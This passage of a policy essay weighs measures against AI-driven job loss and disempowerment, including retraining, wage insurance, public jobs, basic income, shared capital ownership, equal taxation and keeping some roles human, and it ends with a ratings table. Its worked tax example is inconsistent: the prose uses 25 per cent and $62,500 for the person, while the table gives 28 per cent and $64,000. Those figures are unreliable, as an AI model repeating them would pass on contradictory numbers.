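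Governments cannot easily tell which jobs are safe. Federal courses in the United States have included data analysis with Python, a programming language that AI now writes well. Year Up and several other successful sectoral programmes trained people for computer support, which AI can increasingly provide. One of the researchers behind the retraining study told Harvard Gazette (2025) that the trainees in the least exposed occupations had mostly been movers, packagers and drivers of industrial trucks. Robots may still threaten those jobs, even though chatbots do not.

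### Would skilled citizens keep their power?

The strongest argument that upskilling could protect against disempowerment is that skilled people can supervise AI. A judge who understands how an AI system reached a recommendation can reject it, and an official who could do the work without AI can notice its mistakes. Courts, ministries and power companies that needed such people would still depend on human cooperation.

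This argument is strong while AI makes mistakes that people can catch. It is also a reason to teach subjects that employers may stop paying for, because someone who never learned accountancy cannot check an AI accountant. But supervising the work takes far fewer people than doing it. If one auditor can check the work that a hundred clerks used to do, 99 of them lose their leverage, however well they have studied.

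An institution also depends on people for their skill only if it cannot get the same skill from a machine. If AI could check other AI more reliably than people could, a government would need a law to keep human supervisors, and keeping them would slow its work somewhat. Education might help by showing people what they stand to lose, so that they could demand such laws while they still have leverage. Upskilling can therefore support other protections against disempowerment but cannot replace them.

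### Wage insurance, public jobs and basic income

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. The United States offered it to older workers through Trade Adjustment Assistance (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021). The scheme covered half of the loss, up to $10,000 over two years, so someone who went from $45,000 a year to $35,000 got $5,000 a year. Jacobs and Canedy cite later evidence that the scheme helped people return to work sooner and raised their total earnings in the long run.

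Unlike retraining, wage insurance does not require anyone to predict which jobs will survive. It could also reassure workers who fear a fall in income. In Germany, workers with that fear may have done more than the unemployed to bring Hitler to power. But wage insurance pays only people who find work, and two years of payments is a short time if their wages never recover.

The economic adviser Gene Sperling, who served Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, proposed a more ambitious remedy in November 2026. Irwin and Brown report that he wants governments to aim for full employment rather than rely on cash payments. Revenue from AI's productivity gains would pay for jobs in care, education and public services, where many needs go unmet. He argues that when workers are scarce, they can choose between employers and demand better pay. Earlier that year, Congressman Greg Casar's *Tax AI to Create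 Jobs* (2026), in The American Prospect, similarly called for a mass employment programme funded by taxing AI.

Card and colleagues found that past public job schemes did little or nothing to help participants find work later, and sometimes did harm. However, the studies behind this finding mostly judged the schemes by whether they led to ordinary employment. The jobs Sperling proposes could last, and they would be worth having in themselves if they provided care that people needed. The United States has also created public jobs on a large scale before. In 1938 the Works Progress Administration employed more than three million people, about 6 per cent of the labour force.

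Sperling's plan would preserve more of workers' bargaining power than most plans, because a government that relies on carers and teachers has to listen when they strike. That holds only while machines cannot do the same work. If robots could care for the elderly, the care jobs would become a kind of welfare benefit that a government could withdraw as easily as any other.

A basic income would give everyone a regular payment whether or not they worked. Paying $12,000 a year to each of America's roughly 270 million adults would cost $3.2 trillion, about a tenth of current national output. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI would raise output by about a third, and a third of that increase would cover the payments.

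A basic income is the simplest way to stop people falling into poverty, though it may do less for their health than its supporters hope. In an American experiment whose results came out in 2024, 1,000 people on low incomes got $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group, and their physical health did not measurably improve. Their stress fell in the first year, but this improvement faded. Most of them could still get jobs, so the payments might matter more to people with no other income.

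A basic income is weakest against the disempowerment route. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut it by half to help close a budget gap, and the courts upheld his decision. Voters then elected a governor who promised larger payments, but the dividend has usually stayed below what the old formula would have paid. Alaskans could still vote and earn a wage, whereas people without effective votes or wages would have no comparable way to resist a cut.

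### Shared ownership and equal taxes

Giving people a share of the capital would make them less dependent on each year's budget. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and the government spends about 3 per cent of it a year, or roughly $10,000 per citizen. But Norwegians own the fund through the state, so it protects them only as long as they control the state. Individual accounts would be harder to take away, though people in urgent need might sell their shares.

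Existing investment accounts hold far less than people would need to replace their wages. The United States now puts $1,000 into an investment account for each citizen born between 2025 and 2028. At the 8.3 per cent return in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, this would grow to about $4,200 by the child's eighteenth birthday, less than 1 per cent of the balance needed to replace a $40,000 wage.

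Shares can also provide income without control. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta with about 13 per cent of its shares, so the other shareholders cannot outvote him. To reduce disempowerment, public shareholdings would need to carry voting rights as well as dividends, and courts would need to enforce both. Governments would find it easier to acquire the shares early, before AI companies became rich enough to resist.

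Another proposal is to tax labour and capital equally. In 2020 Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 per cent, but equipment and software at only about 5 per cent. This gap can make automation profitable even when it wastes resources. Suppose a task costs $50,000 before tax if a person does it and $58,000 if a machine does. If tax adds 25 per cent to the first cost and 5 per cent to the second, the person costs the employer $62,500 and the machine $60,900.

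| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before tax | $50,000 | $58,000 |
| Cost with 28% tax on work and 5% on machines | $64,000 | $60,900 |
| Cost with 16% tax on both | $58,000 | $67,280 |

The firm buys the machine when taxes are unequal, even though the person does the task more cheaply, but keeps the person when taxes are equal. The reform would discourage "so-so" automation, but it would make no difference if the machine cost $5,000.

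Taxing work and capital at the same rate would also protect public revenue. If a government taxes work at 30 per cent and capital at 15 per cent, its revenue falls from 24 to 16 per cent of national income when labour's share of that income drops from 60 to 5 per cent. A single rate of 24 per cent on both would keep revenue steady and could pay for benefits, aid and emergency defences. But owners can move capital abroad, so countries would need to cooperate. More than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent in 2021, but US-based companies later won an exemption from its main rules.

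Higher taxes on capital could also make a government more attentive to the owners of capital. If nearly all revenue came from a few AI companies, ministers would have more reason to listen to those companies than to voters. Combining the tax with widespread ownership of capital would reduce this danger, because the owners with influence over the government would include more citizens.

### Steering AI and keeping some work human

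Some economists would rather prevent displacement than compensate for it. "We Must Act Now" calls for institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. Governments could fund research on tools that help nurses or electricians do more expert work, and buy such tools for public hospitals and schools. If this succeeded, workers would keep their income and their leverage, which would address all three routes.

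AI is hard to steer toward helping workers rather than replacing them because it has so many uses. A model that helps a nurse make a diagnosis may also be able to make the diagnosis alone, and the company that sells the model may earn more by replacing the nurse. Steering is most promising while people and AI together do better work than AI alone. After that, employers would keep people only if customers, laws or subsidies gave them a reason to.

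Whittlestone suggests keeping some roles human even if people are no better at them than AI. She thinks voters might support a ban on automating certain jobs if they believed that automating them threatened human control. A small precedent is the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Whittlestone also suggests measuring AI's share of national output, which could give governments some of the warning that unemployment figures cannot.

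Reserving a few thousand senior posts for humans might be enough to keep people formally in charge. But to keep soldiers, police officers and clerks who can refuse an order, a country would have to reserve far more jobs, including some that machines did better. A government competing with other countries might then be tempted to automate its army first.

A role reserved for humans also has to involve a real decision. An official who approves 500 AI recommendations an hour has about seven seconds for each and controls very little. The law would have to give such officials enough time and independent information, and they would need the skill to use both. Upskilling them could significantly reduce the risk of disempowerment, though it would involve a limited number of people.

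No single policy addresses every route, and several would work only if governments adopted them before workers lost their leverage. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence and arguments above.

| Policy | Breakdown route | Disempowerment route | Risk-factor route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining and upskilling | Moderate help under partial automation | Little, except for people who supervise AI | Some, if people find secure work |
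| Wage insurance | Good for people who find lower-paid work | Almost none | Some, by reducing fear of lost income |
| Public jobs for full employment | Strong if the pay is adequate | Some, while the work needs people | Some, and more carers and teachers |
| Basic income | Strong against poverty, less certain for health | Weak, because people depend on the state | Some, by reducing hardship |
| Shared capital ownership | Strong only if the shares are large | Potentially strong, with votes and enforceable rights | Some, by narrowing the division |
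| Equal taxes on labour and capital | Modest directly, larger if the revenue funds support | Mixed, since the state may depend on a few owners | Money for emergency defences |
| Steering AI towards complementing workers | Strong if it works | Strong while people add something to AI | Some, by limiting division |
| Keeping some roles human | Little, because it covers few jobs | Potentially strong if the decisions are real | Some, through human checks on AI |
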